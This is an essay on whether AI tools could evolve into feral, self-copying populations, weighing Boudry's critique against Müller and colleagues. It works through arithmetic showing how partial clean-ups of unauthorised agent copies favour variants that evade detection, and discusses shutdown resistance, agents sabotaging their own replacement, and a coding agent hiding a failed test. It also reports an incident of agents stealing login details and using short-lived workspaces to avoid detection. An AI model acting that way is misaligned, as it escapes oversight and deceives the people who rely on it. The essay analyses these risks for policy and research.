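One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive. Parasitic programs evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, but the whole system stayed inside its simulated world.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods, including the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving in that direction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which versions of the machine have offspring. He makes this case more briefly in "Domesticated, not feral", published in *PNAS*.

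The two sides differ most over what people are breeding for. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape human control, whereas farmers bred animals for milk, meat or coats, which would not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeding made animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that runs code and has access to passwords can do far more with extra ability. Boudry is right that ability does not supply a motive, but it makes any motive that comes from elsewhere more dangerous.

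Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding, since people can copy and alter models whose weights are public. Boudry compares users of these models to medieval farmers, who produced crop varieties without a central plan, and thinks that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one selfish type. This is true only of traits on which their tastes differ. Dog breeders disagreed about size and shape, but few wanted a dog that bit its owner. AI users also want many things, but nearly all prefer tools that are cheap and appear to work.

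Some users may select for tools that spread widely online or evade filters. Boudry considers this breeding by people with bad aims, like the design of addictive cigarettes. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred stronger cannabis. The plants had no plan to control people, but controlling a plant's reproduction clearly doesn't protect people from their own tastes.

Boudry thinks a Darwinian explanation of deception would need dishonest systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and says that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This claim is too strong, because a coding agent that hides a failed test may keep a customer who would have left after an honest report, and developers may train later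 models on work that customers accepted. Retraining also removes only the deception that somebody notices. Neither side offers figures on how often deception is profitable in a real market.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complicated AI only by its behaviour, and that tests may miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. The chance that a test of 10,000 tasks finds nothing is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, they can expect about ten disasters a day. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour, without understanding genetics. They did, but they could not copy a dog and sell a million copies in a week, as a company could with an AI agent.

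Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves in demonstrations, although they accept that this ability did not evolve. They want regulation now because the worst outcomes could be irreversible. Boudry dislikes their appeal to the precautionary principle, which in Boudry's view doesn't account for the benefits people lose when they avoid a technology. But both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which is the most important rule for keeping AI out of an open ecosystem.

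### When control is incomplete

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 million copies of an agent are running without permission, and 100 of them have an inherited change that helps them avoid detection. Each copy multiplies into 20 between clean-ups, and each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the evasive ones. The number of ordinary copies then falls to a fifth every round, while the number of evasive ones doubles.

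| Clean-ups | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 10 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 0 | 104,857,600 |

The campaign looks very successful after six rounds, but after twenty there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all are hard to find.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". The example suggests that slightly less control could be enough. If the clean-up removed 96% of the evasive copies, each would leave 0.8 copies per round on average and they would die out. Control has to keep every variant, including any that appear later, below an average of one copy per round. If copying were exact and no copy could evade detection, the original clean-up would remove all the copies in about a dozen rounds.

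Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral and that eliminating them all would be very hard. The likely result would be an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry admits that humans are an exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction, but expects well-behaved AI systems to help people fight feral ones. They would help most if they were at least as capable as the feral systems.

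Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a tool has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Inspectors would judge whether a system can become a lineage by checking whether agents can start new copies, whether prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, whether anything alters them, whether some versions do better than others, and whether agents can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and merged models.

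This is more useful than asking only how intelligent a model is. However, most of Rana and Singh's thresholds are yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves. Inspectors could also try to estimate quantities, such as the average number of copies each unsupervised copy makes before somebody removes it. If that average is 0.8, one escaped agent leads on average to five copies, including itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). If it stays above 1, the population can keep growing until it runs out of computers.

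### How fast a feral tool might change

An escaped AI tool would start with the habits its developers had given it, much as a stray dog starts with those of a domestic dog. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but some establish themselves there anyway, "sometimes to humans' great frustration".

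A domesticated trait disappears faster in the wild if it does more harm and if some members of the population still lack it. Suppose one dog in a thousand carries an older gene variant that makes it warier, and these dogs leave 10% more young than the others once people stop feeding them. The variant would spread to half the population in about 72 generations, or a little over two centuries if a generation takes three years. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 2,000 years. Traits that do no harm can last much longer. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked, for example, that feral dogs still wag their slightly curled tails.

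A program that copied itself once a day would go through about 70 generations in ten weeks, but its traits would change at different rates. Politeness takes few resources, so polite agents might stay polite for a long time, especially if their copies were exact. Usefulness might even increase if escaped agents had to earn money to pay for computing. Obeying an instruction to shut down would probably be one of the first habits to disappear, because an agent that obeys leaves no more copies. But selection could remove the habit only if some copies already lacked it or lost it through a change.

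### Finishing a job and staying in use

Customers want agents that keep working towards a goal through many steps and setbacks, so selection can favour goal pursuit even when people control all the copying. Such an agent needs a goal that lasts as long as the job. Selection for self-preservation, by contrast, favours tools that stay in use whether or not this helps anyone's work.

An agent may resist being switched off simply because it couldn't then finish its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". This reason for staying on comes from the task and disappears when the task ends, though it is easy to mistake for a drive to survive for its own sake. Drexler accepts the logic but notes that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that only reason about them when asked.

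Boudry contrasts the lasting drives of animals with the narrow targets of programs, and says that a language model given no request will wait forever. Readers objected that agents now do far more than wait, and pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. One reader wrote that the agents had stolen login details and used many short-lived workspaces to avoid detection. The reader called this a functional kind of self-preservation, but thought the agents were protecting the task they were optimizing. If so, the incident suggests that agents can pursue a task persistently by means nobody wanted, but it is much weaker evidence that they value their own survival apart from the task.

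A better way to separate the two would be to give an agent a job that ends with its own replacement, such as moving all its work to a better system and then switching itself off. An agent that cares only about the job should comply. If it did everything else well but kept sabotaging the last step, that would be evidence of a drive to keep running. Researchers would still have to find out whether the drive came from selection, from imitating people or from the way developers trained it.

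Tools can also evolve to be hard to remove without having any drive. Suppose two tools do equally good work, but customers drop 10% of the copies of the first each month and only 5% of the second, because the second stores their files in a format no other tool can read. Recommendations then increase the remaining copies of each by 20%. The first tool grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.20, or 1.08, each month, and the second by 0.95 × 1.20, or 1.14. The second would rise from 1% of the two tools' combined copies to half in about 85 months.

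Over seven years, customers might become wary of the file format. If the second tool then attracted only 13% more users each month, it would grow by a factor of about 1.07 and its share of users would fall. If it won instead, the file format would have the effect of keeping the tool in use, but only the seller would want that.

Hendrycks imagines a more extreme outcome: AI systems that can edit their own values come to value fitness itself and outcompete those that value anything else. An AI that understood its market could aim at its own spread more directly than a beetle can. But as long as people control the copying, an AI that openly valued its own spread would give them a reason to stop copying it. To keep being copied, it would have to hide that aim or be useful enough that customers tolerated it.

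### What a tool ecosystem would need

A population of AI tools could evolve goals that last from one task to the next only if it met several conditions at once. Many tools already vary and pass on their differences. There is much less evidence that humans no longer control the copying, or that tools with goals that last beyond the customer's task get copied more.

| Condition | Present evidence |
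|---|---|
| Heritable variation | Strong. People alter weights, prompts and scaffolds, and copies keep many of the changes. |
| Copying that depends on the tool's own traits | Clear in the arithmetic market. In real markets, brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching also matter. |
| Enough generations | Mixed. Some model lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, but many are short. Prompts can change much faster. |
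| Suitable fidelity | Good for weights and text, which copy exactly until someone changes them. Poor for habits, which passed only weakly to new agents in Vaid's experiments. |
| Weak human control of copying | Limited. People still choose most of what gets copied, but nobody controls all the copies of a model with public weights. Müller and colleagues expect control to weaken, while Boudry regards today's AI as fully domesticated. |
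| A payoff for pursuing goals across tasks | Weak. Customers reward agents for finishing long jobs, but none of the selection experiments shows a lasting goal evolving because it brought more copies. |
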